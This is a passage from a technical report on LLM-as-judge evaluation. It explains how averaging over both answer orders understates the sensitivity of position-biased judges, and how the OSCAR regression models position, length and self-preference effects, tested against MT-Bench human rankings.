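The distortion matters more when several judges contribute to a ranking. Some methods give each judge a sensitivity, a number that multiplies the quality gap, so that judges who respond more strongly to quality have more influence. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, average both orders first and then estimate each judge's reliability in this way. Liu and colleagues show that averaging makes judges with a position bias look less sensitive than they are. For answers of similar quality, the apparent sensitivity is

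true sensitivity × (1 − D²),

where D is the share of equal pairs on which the judge picks the first answer, minus the share on which it picks the second. With an order effect of 0.4, D is about 0.2 and the sensitivity falls by only 4%. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, and its sensitivity appears to be only 36% of the true value.

The formula was accurate on real verdicts. Liu and colleagues estimated position effects on one set of questions and used them to predict how much each judge's sensitivity would fall on another set if position were ignored. Across 15 judges, the predicted and actual ratios had a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. Averaging both orders left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of its corrected sensitivity, while the median judge kept 93%.

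The OSCAR method estimates candidates' quality together with each judge's sensitivity, position effect, preference for length and preference for its own model family. Adding only position to a model that already included sensitivities reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23% on four data sets. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because a model that accounts for a judge's preference for the answer shown first will predict that judge's verdicts better even if the model's quality scores are no more accurate.

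The more relevant test compares the rankings with human votes. On MT-Bench, OSCAR ranked GPT-4 first, as people did, while the model that ignored position ranked Claude-v1 first. There were only six candidates, and the two rankings differed only in the order of the top two. The test also doesn't show that OSCAR ranks candidates better than averaging over both orders does, because it didn't compare the two methods.

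Liu and colleagues conclude that low sensitivity alone doesn't make a judge unreliable, but an evaluator may still have good reason to drop a judge with a strong position bias. If a judge picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, its verdict on a close pair carries only 36% as much information as one from an unbiased judge with the same sensitivity, even when the statistical model accounts for the bias correctly. The evaluator would therefore need almost three times as many comparisons. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of its swapped comparisons, and its estimated sensitivity was zero even after the correction.

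Averaging is the better choice when the evaluator has one judge and a complete set of swapped pairs and only needs a ranking, because it is easier to explain and doesn't depend on quality and position adding up in log-odds. The regression is worth the extra assumptions when many swaps are missing, when several judges need different weights, or when the evaluator needs win probabilities.
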